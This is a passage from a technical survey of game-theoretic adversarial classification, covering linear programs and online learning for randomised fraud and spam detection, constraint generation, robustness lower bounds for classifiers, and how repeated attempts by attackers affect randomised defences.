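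It is less striking compared with a defender who never flags anything. Among half a million vectors, each type has one that earns almost 20, so this defender loses 0.1 × 20 = 2.00 per input.

To see how much better the optimal strategy does, assume that the four types are equally common and lower every gain bound from 20 to 20 − g. For each type, a share g/10 of the vectors earn more than the bound, by g/2 on average. The stake at these vectors is about 20 plus a detected loss spread evenly between 10 and 20, so the average of 1/S is 0.1 × ln(40/30) = 0.0288. Ignoring the few vectors that attract more than one type, the average detection probability is

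4 × (g/10) × (g/2) × 0.0288 = 0.00575 g².

Normal inputs make up 0.9 of the total and a false alarm causes an average loss of 15, so false alarms add 0.9 × 15 × 0.00575 g² = 0.078 g² to the loss. Attack losses fall by 0.1 g. The net reduction in loss is largest at g = 0.64, where it is 0.032, and the optimal loss is about 1.97.

A defender who never flags anything thus scores 1.97/2.00, or about 98 per cent. The score changes little if some attacker types are more common than others. Even if almost all attackers belonged to one type, the saving would be about 0.13, and this defender would score about 94 per cent.

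After seeing 100 inputs, the program evidently does not raise far too many alarms, since flagging everything would lose about 12.5 per input and score 16 per cent. But a ratio near 100 cannot show that the program learned anything useful, because learning can only raise the ratio from 98 to 100. A better measure would be the share of the 0.032 that the learned strategy saves.

A sample of 100 has only ten attacks on average, or two or three of each type. A rough estimate of the sampling error suggests that the program then achieves a little under half of the possible saving, which would still score about 99 per cent. With 1,000 inputs it should achieve more than 90 per cent of the saving. Since 1,000 is far fewer than 524,288, the claim that training does not depend on |V| probably holds in this game, though the evidence for it is the theory rather than the ratio at N = 100.

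### Learning while classifying

Some defenders have no records to train on. The online method begins with any G in the allowed range and corrects it after every input. In round t, the defender flags the incoming vector v with probability π_G(v), learns who sent it, and then makes one of two changes:

- after an attack by type i, it lowers G_i by 1/√t;
- after a normal input with π_G(v) > 0, it raises G_i by C(v)/(S_i(v)√t), where i is the type whose bound determines π_G(v).

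If the new value falls outside the range, the defender moves it back to the nearest end. The defender changes nothing after a normal input that it would never have flagged.

In the four-vector example, when G is between 2 and 5, each attack lowers it by one step, a normal input of 10 raises it by 2/5 of a step, and a normal input of 11 raises it by 2/10. Attacks make up a fifth of all inputs, so G falls by an average of 0.2 − 0.056 = 0.144 steps per input. When G is between 1 and 2, normal inputs of 01 also raise it by a full step each, so it rises by an average of 0.096 steps per input. G therefore settles around 2, and its fluctuations shrink as the steps get smaller over time.

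Roussillon and Loiseau measure success by the Stackelberg regret, the defender's total expected loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The comparison assumes that attackers would have responded to the fixed strategy. If their attacks were instead assumed to stay the same, flagging nothing would look best after a long run of 01s, even though the thief would have switched to 11 if nothing were flagged.

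Both of their regret bounds come from a 2003 theorem by Martin Zinkevich on gradient descent and have the form

R(T) ≤ D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2) L²,

where D is the largest distance between two strategies and L is the largest possible gradient. A defender who learns the list π directly has D² = |V|, because two lists can differ by 1 in every entry. A defender who learns G has a D equal to the length of the diagonal of the box of allowed bounds, and an L equal to the larger of 1 and the highest ratio C(v)/S_i(v). This is Theorem 3. Neither quantity grows merely because there are more vectors.

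The proof replaces the real loss with the training loss, which is G_i after an attack by a type-i attacker and C(v)π_G(v) after a normal input v. The training loss is convex in G, as Zinkevich's theorem requires. It is also never lower than the real expected loss, because type-i attackers can gain at most G_i against π_G.

One example has 30 binary features, a million rounds and the payoffs of the random game. If the attackers can choose not to attack, each of the four gain bounds lies between 0 and 20.

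| What the defender learns | D² | L | Bound on total regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the list π | 1.07 × 10^9 | 40 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 540,000 |
| the bounds G | 1,600 | 1 | 801,000 | 0.80 |

The first bound is vacuous because no two outcomes in a round differ by more than 40. Reducing it to 1 per round would take about 3 × 10^17 rounds. The second bound, 0.80 per round, is informative but still large, since never flagging loses only 0.032 more per round than the optimum.

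The step size of 1/√t does not adjust to the scale of the payoffs, so the bound depends on whether the bank counts in euros or cents. Multiplying every step by D/(L√2), here about 28, lowers the bound to √2 · D · L · √T, or about 57,000 in total and 0.057 per round.

In simulations of the random game with up to 19 features, Roussillon and Loiseau observed a regret below 5,000 after 50,000 rounds, compared with a bound of at least 150,000. (They put D near 40, which fits a lower limit of 0, but by their own definition the lower limit is about −10 and D is about 60.) The regret hardly changed with the number of features but grew with the number of attacker types, as the theorem suggests. Never flagging anything would produce a regret of only about 0.032 × 50,000 = 1,600, so a regret below 5,000 again doesn't prove that the defender learned anything useful. It is more convincing that G came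 close to the optimal bounds within about 10,000 rounds from random starting points, even with 19 features. A defender can avoid much of the early loss in such a game by starting at the upper end of the range, where it flags nothing, instead of at a random point.

### Missing feedback and attackers who learn

The online method assumes that after every round the defender learns whether the input was an attack and, if there are several types of attacker, which type sent it. But banks learn of many frauds only weeks later, when customers complain. If a bank blocks a payment and the customer never calls, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. Identifying the type is harder, because a thief who tests a stolen card and one who shops with it can send the same vector.

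Research has made progress on games with weaker feedback, such as the bandit setting, where the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies games in which a defender guards targets. It reports an expected regret that grows like √T under bandit feedback, even if an adversary chooses the sequence of attackers and several of them strike at once. A detector has far more vectors than an airport has targets, so before using the method for detection, a defender would have to check how the regret depends on the number of targets.

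The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a similar approach for classifying people who alter their features to get a better result. If the learner's loss after people respond is convex in the classifier's parameters, standard bandit methods keep the Stackelberg regret growing more slowly than T. Convexity usually requires special assumptions about what people want in that field, but in the detection game it follows from the formula for π_G.

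The mix of attackers may also change over time. Theorem 3 still holds, because Zinkevich's theorem applies to any sequence of convex losses, but it measures regret against a single fixed strategy. A defender might do better by adjusting G to side information, such as the day of the week or news of a data breach. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that if an adversary picks both the side information and the attacker types, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round need not shrink to zero. The paper shows that learning is possible if a function from a sufficiently simple class links the side information to the attacker types.

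Real attackers may also have to learn, in which case they will not respond optimally from the start. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a player can find a nearly optimal commitment strategy in a polynomial number of rounds against an opponent that always gives its best response, but may need exponentially many rounds against some opponents that learn from average past results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) argues that the usual regret guarantees make little sense for people who modify their features, because their options change from round to round and can be infinite.

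These difficulties matter less in the detection game because the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and does not have to infer them from behaviour. The bound G_i limits a type-i attacker's expected gain from every vector, including badly chosen ones. So even if attackers respond poorly, the defender's average loss exceeds the min-max loss by at most the regret bound divided by T, although the defender may miss a chance to exploit their mistakes.

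An online defender can publish G after every round, but it must keep the random draw for the next input secret. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a model without this secrecy, in which the learner draws a classifier at random and shows it to the person it is about to classify, who then responds to that classifier. Under this rule, the bank in the four-vector example gains nothing by randomising. Its expected payoff is an average of the worst-case payoffs of fixed classifiers, so it cannot exceed the worst-case payoff of the best fixed classifier.

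## Attackers who can only modify a given input

The model so far lets every attacker type send any vector. Many real attackers start with a given input and can change only some of its features, or lose something with each change. A malware author's program has to keep working after every change, and a spammer's message still has to sell something.

### Turning starting inputs into types

Call the vector that an attacker would send if there were no detector its starting input x. The defender can treat each starting input as an attacker type with a share p_x of all attackers. If this type can reach only the vectors in a set R(x), the linear program keeps the payoff constraints

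G_x ≥ U_x^u(v) − π(v) S_x(v)

for the vectors v in R(x) and drops the others. Dropping constraints cannot lower the optimum, so a restriction on attackers never hurts a defender who knows about it.

If modifying an input costs the attacker money, the payoffs include that cost. Suppose an unmodified attack is worth g(x), turning x into v costs k(x, v), and a caught attacker gets nothing for the attack. The undetected gain is then g(x) − k(x, v), the detected loss is k(x, v), and the detection stake is g(x) for every v. The defender does not receive the money the attacker spends on the modification. As shown earlier, the computed strategy in this case is right when both sides move simultaneously, but a defender who commits publicly may be able to do better.

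Changes can also weaken the attack, as when a spammer replaces a word with a less persuasive one. The defender's loss then falls along with the attacker's gain, and the zero-sum argument applies in full. The four-vector example is such a case. The thief starts with input 11, a large payment to an unfamiliar merchant, which has a value of 10. Switching to a familiar merchant halves the value, and making the payment small cuts it to a fifth, so inputs 10, 01 and 00 are worth 5, 2 and 1 respectively.

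Now suppose that the thieves cannot choose the merchant. Half of them can pay only unfamiliar merchants, so they can reach only 01 and 11. The other half can pay only familiar merchants, so they can reach only 00 and 10. The bank's best strategy becomes π = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8), with gain bounds of 2 for the first half and 1 for the second, and its payoff rises from −0.608 to −0.556. The bank now flags 10 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, because thieves limited to familiar merchants can no longer switch to 01.

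A feature that no attacker can change is therefore valuable. It splits the program into separate programs, one for each value of the feature, which the defender can solve independently. By contrast, the defender should ignore a feature that attackers can change without penalty.

Limiting the attacker's reach also makes the linear program smaller. With 50 binary features, the number of vectors within a few changes of a starting input is as follows.

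| Changes allowed | Reachable vectors per starting input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

Costs also limit how many changes an attacker will make. If an attack is worth 10 and each change costs 3, an attacker will make at most three. With 50 features, 500 starting inputs and up to two changes to each input, the program has at most 638,000 payoff constraints, which an ordinary solver can handle, whereas the unrestricted program is too large to store. But the spammer in the 2004 experiment by Dalvi and colleagues could add up to 20 words, and an attacker who can change 20 of 50 features can reach a tenth of all possible inputs.

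### When every recorded attack is a type

The defender still has to find out which inputs attackers start from. *Adversarial AI* (Vorobeychik, 2016) proposes inferring this from the training data by treating each recorded malicious input as the starting input of an attacker, who revealed a preference by choosing it. The number of attacker types then grows with the number of recorded attacks.

The formula for π_G still works if the maximum is taken over only the types that can reach v. But G now contains one number per recorded attack, or 481 for the spam messages in the 2004 experiment. The regret bound for the online method grows with the square root of the number of types. If the gain bounds have the same range, the regret bound is about 11 times as high with 481 types as with four.

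New attackers are a bigger problem, because they may start from inputs that are not on record. If the bank in the last example had seen only the thieves who pay unfamiliar merchants, it would flag 11 with probability 0.8 and never flag 10. A thief who can pay only familiar merchants would then gain 5 every time. Roussillon and Loiseau could learn from small samples because all attackers of a type share one gain bound. This advantage is lost when every attacker is its own type.

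In the extreme case, each attacker can send only its starting input. Then G_x = U_x^u(x) − π(x) S_x(x), so G is just another way of writing π. Each vector can be considered separately, and the defender should flag x exactly when

p_a p_x S_x(x) > (1 − p_a) C(x) P0(x).

The problem is ordinary classification when attackers cannot modify the input they are given. When all attackers can produce any input under the same conditions, a single bound on their gain is enough. Attackers who can produce only some inputs fall between these two cases.

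Clustering similar starting inputs can reduce the number of attacker types. Suppose that the attackers in a cluster can reach the same vectors, and that their gains and losses each differ from those of one representative by at most δ. Replacing the attackers with their representatives then changes the defender's guaranteed payoff under any strategy by at most p_a δ, so a strategy optimised against the representatives falls short of the best guaranteed payoff by at most 2 p_a δ. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, also cluster the attackers' objectives to keep their optimisation problem manageable. In an experiment on network attacks in his slides *Cyber Games*, Vorobeychik (2013) merged nine attacker types into groups and found that relatively few groups were enough for nearly optimal solutions.

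A recorded attack may not show what the attacker prefers, however, because it may already be a disguise, like the 490-euro payment of a thief who would rather spend 5,000. In the four-vector example, a thief at equilibrium uses 01 in 72 per cent of attacks, although 11 is worth five times as much. A bank that used these records as starting inputs would protect 11 too little. Starting inputs are more reliable if they come from a period or channel without a detector.

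### Separating prediction from the decision to act

*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) divides the defender's work into two parts. A learning algorithm infers attackers' preferences from past data. An optimisation then sets how often the defender acts on each input, given how attackers will respond and how many inputs the defender can inspect. Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues call this separation their main conceptual contribution in *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, a Sandia National Laboratories project report.

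The division helps in practice because a learning algorithm such as naive Bayes can estimate the probability μ(x) that an input x is malicious even if x never occurred in the data. The defender therefore gets a weight for every possible starting input.

Vorobeychik's 2013 slides contain an early version of the optimisation. In the notation used here, X is a finite set of inputs, B(x) is the benefit from letting a normal input x through, and g(x) is the value of an unmodified attack. A share s of the attackers is static and always sends x. The rest adapt, and an attack loses value exponentially with the distance d(x, v) between the starting input and the vector sent. The program is to maximise

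Σ_x (1 − μ(x)) B(x) (1 − π(x)) − Σ_x μ(x) [s g(x)(1 − π(x)) + (1 − s) G_x]

subject to

- G_x ≥ g(x) e^(−λ d(x, v)) (1 − π(v)) for every x and v in X;
- Σ_x π(x) ≤ c|X|, where c is the share of inputs that the defender can inspect;
- 0 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1.

B(x) plays the same role as the false-alarm cost, since the defender loses this benefit by blocking a normal input. The parameter λ sets how quickly an attack loses value as the input is changed. At λ = 0 every vector is equally useful to the attacker, and for very large λ only the starting input is useful. The four-vector example corresponds to a version that weights the features differently in the distance.

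Vorobeychik notes that a threshold on μ(x) is optimal when all attackers are static and there is no inspection limit. In the linear program, flagging x prevents μ(x) g(x) in attack losses and forfeits (1 − μ(x)) B(x), so the defender should flag x when μ(x) is above B(x)/(B(x) + g(x)). If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. With an inspection limit, the defender ranks the inputs above the threshold by μ(x) and inspects from the top until reaching the limit. Once attackers adapt, this ranking is no longer enough, because they may disguise an attack as an input with a low μ(x).

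Vorobeychik tested the linear program on spam collections from 2005 to 2008, in which half of the messages were spam. When trained on the 2005 data and tested on all four years, it did 10 to 20 per cent better than the baseline. Against a simulated attacker who maximised its own payoff, it was in some cases nearly 100 per cent better than the alternatives, even with simple naive Bayes estimates for μ(x). Its performance hardly changed when the attacker's parameters were wrong by about 30 per cent, or when the simulated attacker's gains fell polynomially instead of exponentially with distance.

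The simulated results favour the program, but it was built for this kind of attacker. The smaller improvement on real messages from later years is better evidence, because those spammers were not following a model. The tests also used a finite or sampled X. Vorobeychik himself called this problematic and suggested looking for a formula to approximate the detection probabilities.

An earlier paper had taken a simpler approach to randomising. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, let the defender mix only two trained classifiers, with error rates ε_1 ≥ ε_2, which disagree on a share Δ of inputs. If the defender uses the worse one with probability p, an attacker who tries to learn the rule from its past decisions errs on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. In their basic model, the defender gives this error a weight β and its own error a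 weight 1 − β. The best p is then 1/2 if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε_1 − ε_2),

and 0 if the inequality is reversed. Gradual mixing never pays, because the objective is linear on either side of p = 1/2. The larger program can return intermediate probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.8 because it accounts for what each vector is worth to an attacker.

Vorobeychik and Li also prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn it from the defender's decisions. This supports the cautious assumption that attackers know the defender's rule.

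### A compact formula for the detection probabilities

If there are 50 binary features and any vector can be the starting input, the program has about 10^15 detection probabilities and 10^30 payoff constraints. Li and Vorobeychik's 2015 paper uses a parity basis to reduce the number of variables and generates constraints only when needed.

A parity function χ_A belongs to a set A of binary features. χ_A(v) is +1 if an even number of the features in A equal 1, and −1 if the number is odd. For the empty set it is always +1. Any list of detection probabilities is a weighted sum of parity functions:

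π(v) = Σ_A a_A χ_A(v), where a_A is the average of π(v) χ_A(v) over all vectors.

There are 2^k parity functions for k features, so the full sum is no shorter than the list. Using only a few of the functions makes the sum shorter. For example, with 50 features, only 1,276 parity functions involve at most two of them.

In the four-vector example, the optimal list (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) has these weights.

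| Features in A | Weight a_A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.35 |
| payment size | −0.35 |
| merchant | −0.05 |
| both | 0.05 |

Deleting the last two weights, which are small, changes the list to (0, 0, 0.7, 0.7). The thief can then gain 3 from 11, and the bank is guaranteed only −0.824, which is worse than the best fixed rule. The bank should instead put the shortened formula into the linear program and optimise the two remaining weights. They become 0.4 and −0.4, the list becomes (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8), and the guarantee is −0.656. The loss is about 8 per cent greater than with all four weights.

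The program remains linear because each π(v), the inspection limit and the average false-alarm loss are linear in the weights.

How much the defender loses depends on the chosen parity functions, and the 2015 paper includes a method for estimating a compact set of them. Some strategies have no compact set. A rule that depends on a single feature needs only two parity functions, but a rule that flags an input only when ten particular words all occur needs 1,024, all with weights of equal size. A short formula would leave out most of the rule for a spam filter that relies on such combinations.

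### Letting the attacker supply the constraints

The shorter formula leaves a program with few variables but still far too many constraints. Most of these constraints do not matter, because most vectors are poor choices for an attacker. Constraint generation starts with a few constraints and adds others as follows.

1. Solve the program with the constraints collected so far.
2. For each attacker type, find the reachable vector with the highest expected gain against the resulting π.
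3. If this gain exceeds the type's gain bound, add the payoff constraint for that vector and return to step 1. If no type exceeds its bound, stop.

If the detection probabilities come from a formula, the defender also has to search for vectors where the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, and add the missing bound.

In the four-vector example with one thief who starts from 11, the bank first solves the program with only the payoff constraint for 11. Because the program includes no other attack, its solution always flags 11 and sets G = 0, and the bank's computed payoff is −0.08. The thief's best response is to switch to a familiar merchant and use 10, which gains 5. This is more than G, so the bank adds the constraint G ≥ 5 − 5π(10) and solves again.

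| Round | Constraints | π for 00, 01, 10, 11 | G | Program's value | Thief's best response | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.08 | 10, gains 5 | −1.08 |
| 2 | 10, 11 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.32 | 01, gains 2 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 01, 10, 11 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 2 | −0.608 | gains 2 | −0.608 |

In round 3, the thief cannot gain more than G, so the strategy is optimal. The constraint for 00 never entered the program. Omitting one constraint out of four saves little, but in a large program the vast majority may never be needed.

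The table also gives upper and lower bounds, in every round, on the best payoff a defender can guarantee. The program's value is an upper bound because some constraints are missing, and the current strategy's payoff against the attacker's best response is a lower bound. The defender can stop early once the two bounds are close enough.

The hard step is finding the best response, which is NP-hard in general over a large feature space. A defender may have to use a heuristic, such as changing one feature at a time for as long as the gain increases. The ceiling remains valid however the constraints were found, but the floor is no longer guaranteed, because the heuristic may have missed a better attack. If the search in the example missed both 00 and 01, the loop would stop after round 2 and report −0.32, although the strategy guarantees only −0.72.

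Some of the guarantee survives if the search has a known accuracy. Suppose it always finds a vector whose gain is within ε_x of the best for type x. When the loop stops, no attacker of that type can gain more than G_x + ε_x, so the strategy is within

p_a Σ_x p_x ε_x

of the best possible. (With a shortened formula for π, this means the best strategy that the formula can express.) Without a known ε_x there is no such bound, though the strategy still holds against attackers who search no better than the defender does. That is a risky assumption about attackers with time and money.

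A defender can also use a fast search during the loop and an exact one at the end. Vorobeychik did this for a related problem, in which a defender blocks some steps of a network attack and the attacker plans a route around them. A heuristic planner generated the attack plans, and an exact integer program checked the final answer. The loop ends only when the exact search finds no better attack, so the result is still provably optimal.

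A similar procedure can be used for fixed classifiers, but the defender's problem is then a mixed-integer linear program, which is much harder to solve than a linear program because some variables must be whole numbers. Vorobeychik reports that this method made a linear classifier significantly more robust to evasion than alternatives, and only slightly less accurate when nobody tried to evade it. The attackers in that work could replace words with synonyms, which a simple count of changes does not capture.

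*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) replaces the exact optimisation with retraining. The defender trains a classifier, computes how each attacker would evade it, adds these evasions to the training data, labelled as attacks, and trains again. This works with any learning algorithm. Li and Vorobeychik found that it performs nearly as well as the exact method on binary features and scales better. But a defender who retrains a single fixed classifier loses the benefit of randomising.

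### The lowest possible error under bounded perturbations

Research on image classifiers uses similar programs for a different purpose. They find the lowest error any classifier can achieve when an attacker may shift each input by a small amount, such as a slight change to every pixel. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* describes such limits on the attacker as usually based on a highly stylized cost of modification. These limits are convenient for images, but a malware author faces others, such as having to keep the features that the malware needs to run.

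Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of inputs that belong to different classes. If the attacker can shift both to the same point, no classifier can get both right there. Let q(x) be the probability that the classifier gets x right under the worst allowed shift. The lowest error on a finite dataset follows from maximising the average of q(x) subject to

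q(x) + q(y) ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair, and 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1.

This is a special case of the payoff constraints. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if undetected and 0 if detected. If an attacker who starts from x can reach a vector v, then G_x ≥ 1 − π(v), so the probability of catching this attacker, q(x) = 1 − G_x, is at most π(v). If a normal input y can also end up at v, the probability q(y) that the classifier gets it right is at most 1 − π(v). Adding the two limits gives q(x) + q(y) ≤ 1.

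The dual of this program matches inputs of one class with conflicting inputs of the other. With 100 inputs in each class, 20 separate conflicting pairs force at least 20 errors, an error rate of at least 10 per cent. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the largest lower bound found this way is achievable if the classifier can take any form. For two classes, the program always has an optimal solution in which every q(x) is 0 or 1, so a fixed classifier can do as well as a randomised one. Randomising helps in the four-vector example because the vectors differ in value to the thief.

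With three or more classes, considering only pairs of inputs is not enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) builds a conflict hypergraph, which links any group of inputs from different classes that the attacker can shift to a common point. The probabilities of correct classification in each group can sum to at most 1. For example, if any two of three images from three classes can be shifted to a common image, the probabilities for each pair can sum to at most 1.

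| Can all three be shifted to one image? | Best fixed classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| no | 1 of 3 right | each right with probability 1/2 |
| yes | 1 of 3 right | each right with probability 1/3 |

Checking only pairs would give 1/2 in both rows and understate the lowest possible error in the second. But the number of groups grows quickly. Ten classes with 1,000 images each have 10^30 possible groups of ten with one image from each class. Dai and colleagues found that the full calculation required a prohibitive amount of computation, so they also solved variants of the game that require less and give upper and lower bounds on the optimal error.

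These programs share the detection program's basic form, with one probability per point and linear constraints, but they contain no gains, detection penalties or separate false-alarm costs. Every mistake counts equally, and the attacker incurs no penalty for shifting an input within the limit. The attacker can also shift inputs of every class, whereas in fraud detection ordinary customers do not disguise themselves. A developer can use the result as a benchmark for how much of a classifier's error on a given dataset better training could remove and how much is unavoidable. If the dataset is a random sample, the benchmark on average underestimates the unavoidable error on new inputs, because the best classifier for a sample also fits its chance patterns.

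## Checking a computed strategy before relying on it

The dual certificate proves that a strategy is optimal for the numbers given to the solver. It does not show whether the attack rate was right, whether the defender misjudged the attackers' gains, or whether a blocked attacker tries again. A defender can check each of these before using the strategy.

### Varying the attack rate and the normal inputs

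The easiest check is to solve the program again with different inputs. Dritsoula and colleagues note that standard methods can analyse how sensitive a linear program is to its parameters, but the ranges that solvers report usually apply to one coefficient at a time. A change in the attack rate alters the weight of every false alarm, so solving again is safer. In the four-vector example, solving again gives these strategies.

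| Attack rate | G | π for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1% to 6.5% | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 6.5% to 27% | 2 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| 27% to 58% | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
| above 58% | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The payoff is continuous at the boundaries where the strategy jumps, so at exactly 27 per cent the two neighbouring strategies are equally good. If the true rate is 30 per cent, a bank that planned for 20 per cent loses 0.782 per input instead of 0.741. Larger errors add more to the loss. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the same bank loses 0.295, about twice the 0.149 it would lose by flagging only 11, half of the time.

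If a bank puts the rate between 5 and 10 per cent, the better strategy changes within that range, so the bank can compare the two candidates at both ends. The stricter one, with G = 2, has a loss 0.05 higher than the other at 5 per cent and 0.11 lower at 10 per cent. It is therefore the better choice unless the bank thinks the low end is much more likely.

Some error in the distribution of normal inputs would also leave the strategy unchanged. The share of normal payments with the vector 01 could fall from 30 to 18 per cent, and the share with 00 rise by the same amount, before the strategy changed.

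### Getting a gain wrong

Errors in the attackers' payoffs can do more damage. Suppose an undetected 11 is really worth 20 to the thief instead of 10, and costs the bank the same amount. The bank still flags 11 with probability 0.8, so the thief's expected gain rises from 2 to 4, and the bank's payoff falls from −0.608 to −1.008.

If the attacker's true gain from an undetected v exceeds the assumed gain by e, the attacker's expected gain from v rises by (1 − π(v))e. Errors in the assumed gain therefore matter most for vectors that the defender never flags. Underestimating the gain from 01 by 2 does as much harm as underestimating the gain from 11 by 10.

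It helps to know whether guessing too low or too high is safer. The table shows the bank's guaranteed payoff when it assumes a low or high value for one vector and the true value is low or high.

| Assumed undetected gain | Payoff if the low value is true | Payoff if the high value is true |
|---|---|---|
| 11 is worth 10 | −0.608 | −1.008 |
| 11 is worth 20 | −0.616 | −0.616 |
| 01 is worth 2 | −0.608 | −1.008 |
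| 01 is worth 4 | −0.824 | −0.824 |

For 11, the bank should assume the high value. This raises π(11) from 0.8 to 0.9, which adds only 0.008 to the false-alarm loss because normal customers rarely send 11. For 01, overestimating adds 0.216 to the loss and underestimating adds 0.184. Both increases are large, so the bank should work on a better estimate.

The bank can also represent its uncertainty in the program with two attacker types, one for each value. Flagging 11 with probability 0.9 is then worthwhile if more than 2 per cent of thieves value it at 20.

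### Attackers who try again

The program treats every input separately, so it doesn't account for repeated attempts. Suppose a blocked payment costs the thief nothing, the bank makes a fresh random draw each time, and the thief stops after one success. The probability that at least one of ten tries at 11 succeeds is then 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, for an expected gain of 8.9.

This does not contradict the gain bound of 2, because the bound applies to each input and the thief makes 4.46 attempts on average, each worth 2. The repeated attempts raise the attack rate. If thieves sent a fifth of inputs when each tried once, they now send 53 per cent. At that rate the program flags 11 with probability 0.9, which leads thieves to try 6.5 times on average and raises their share to 62 per cent. The program's solution is then to flag everything.

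Raising the flagging probabilities a little does not fix this, because the thief can always fall back on 01 for a gain of 2, and any chance of getting 10 or 11 through first adds to that gain. If retries are free, the bank can hold the thief to 2 only by flagging 10 and 11 every time, which is the best fixed rule from the start of the example.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who resubmit the same input to a randomised image classifier until it makes a mistake. They call this weakness the "Nag Factor". If the classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker.

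They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the accuracy of a version with fixed noise stayed level. (The comparison holds on average over images. Fixed noise that happens to produce a mistake on one image produces it every time.)

Fixing the random numbers can lower accuracy under attack, as Lucas and colleagues found in another test. A defence called DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Against an attack from a standard test suite, the original version classified 88 per cent of images correctly, a version with one fixed noise pattern 67 per cent, and a version alternating between two patterns 83 per cent. The researchers conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise and that designers should avoid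 randomness when possible. But the 21-point drop is a substantial loss for a defender whose attackers know the fixed pattern.

### When to make a new draw

The bank faces the same choice. Suppose it draws one threshold t each morning and keeps it all day. A thief can try 11 first, then 10, and use 01 if the bank blocks both. With probability 0.2, 11 goes through. With probability 0.2, 11 is blocked but 10 goes through. Otherwise the thief uses 01. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2. A thief with many payments to make can repeat whatever worked for the rest of the day, and can tell others about it.

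| The bank's procedure | Expected gain from one success in up to ten tries | Average gain per payment over many payments |
|---|---|---|
| new draw for every payment | 8.9 | 2 |
| one draw held all day | 4.2 | about 4.2 |
| new draw for every payment, card blocked after the first alarm | 2 | at most 2 |

Fresh draws suit a bank that worries about large numbers of attacks, and held draws reduce the harm from a single thief who keeps retrying. Blocking the card addresses both problems, but each false alarm then does more harm to genuine customers, so the bank has to raise C(v) and solve the linear program again. A thief with ten stolen cards still gets ten attempts, so the bank has to count each card as a separate attack.

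If blocking is impossible, the bank can compute t from the card number with a secret function. Retrying the same payment on the same card then always gives the same answer, and what the thief learns from one card doesn't help with the next. The thief can still work down from 11 to 01 on each card, for an expected gain of 4.2.

In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the defender also makes a fresh draw before each interaction, selecting one complete configuration of monitors. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome when choosing a route. Drawing whole configurations ensures that each one stays within the available resources.

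An attacker may also probe the detector to learn how it works. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) considers attackers who see only whether a probe was accepted, and who may not realise that the replies are partly random. Such an attacker might see one 11 accepted, assume that 11 is safe, and then have four out of five later ones rejected. An attacker who sent 100 probes could estimate π(11) to within a few percentage points. If the detector makes a fresh random draw each time, this knowledge is no threat, because the min-max strategy already assumes that attackers have it.

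### What a new feature is worth

A defender unhappy with the computed payoff may consider measuring another feature of each input. Dritsoula and colleagues examined this decision in a small experiment on network intrusion. The defender sees how many times a user accesses a valuable server in two time slots (0, 1 or 2). A possible second feature is the user's ratio of failed to successful connections to other machines. Earlier research had found that this ratio is usually low for benign scanners such as search engines and often high for malicious ones.

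The combinations give six attack vectors. Each access to the server is worth 1 to the attacker, and the search for other targets is worth 4.1 with a high ratio and 2 with a low one. Detection reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by 1, and the attack rate is 0.2. Normal users access the server in each slot with probability 0.3 and have a low ratio with probability 0.8.

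The experiment compares four scenarios. The payoffs in the table follow from these parameters if the two features are independent among normal users. Each payoff is divided by the attack rate to give a value per attack.

| Scenario | Defender | Attacker | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uses only the access count | knows this | −5.46 |
| 2 | adds the ratio and adapts to the attacks of scenario 1 | has not noticed | −4.87 |
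| 3 | keeps the classifier of scenario 2 | has noticed and adapts | −5.51 |
| 4 | uses both features in equilibrium | knows this | −5.17 |

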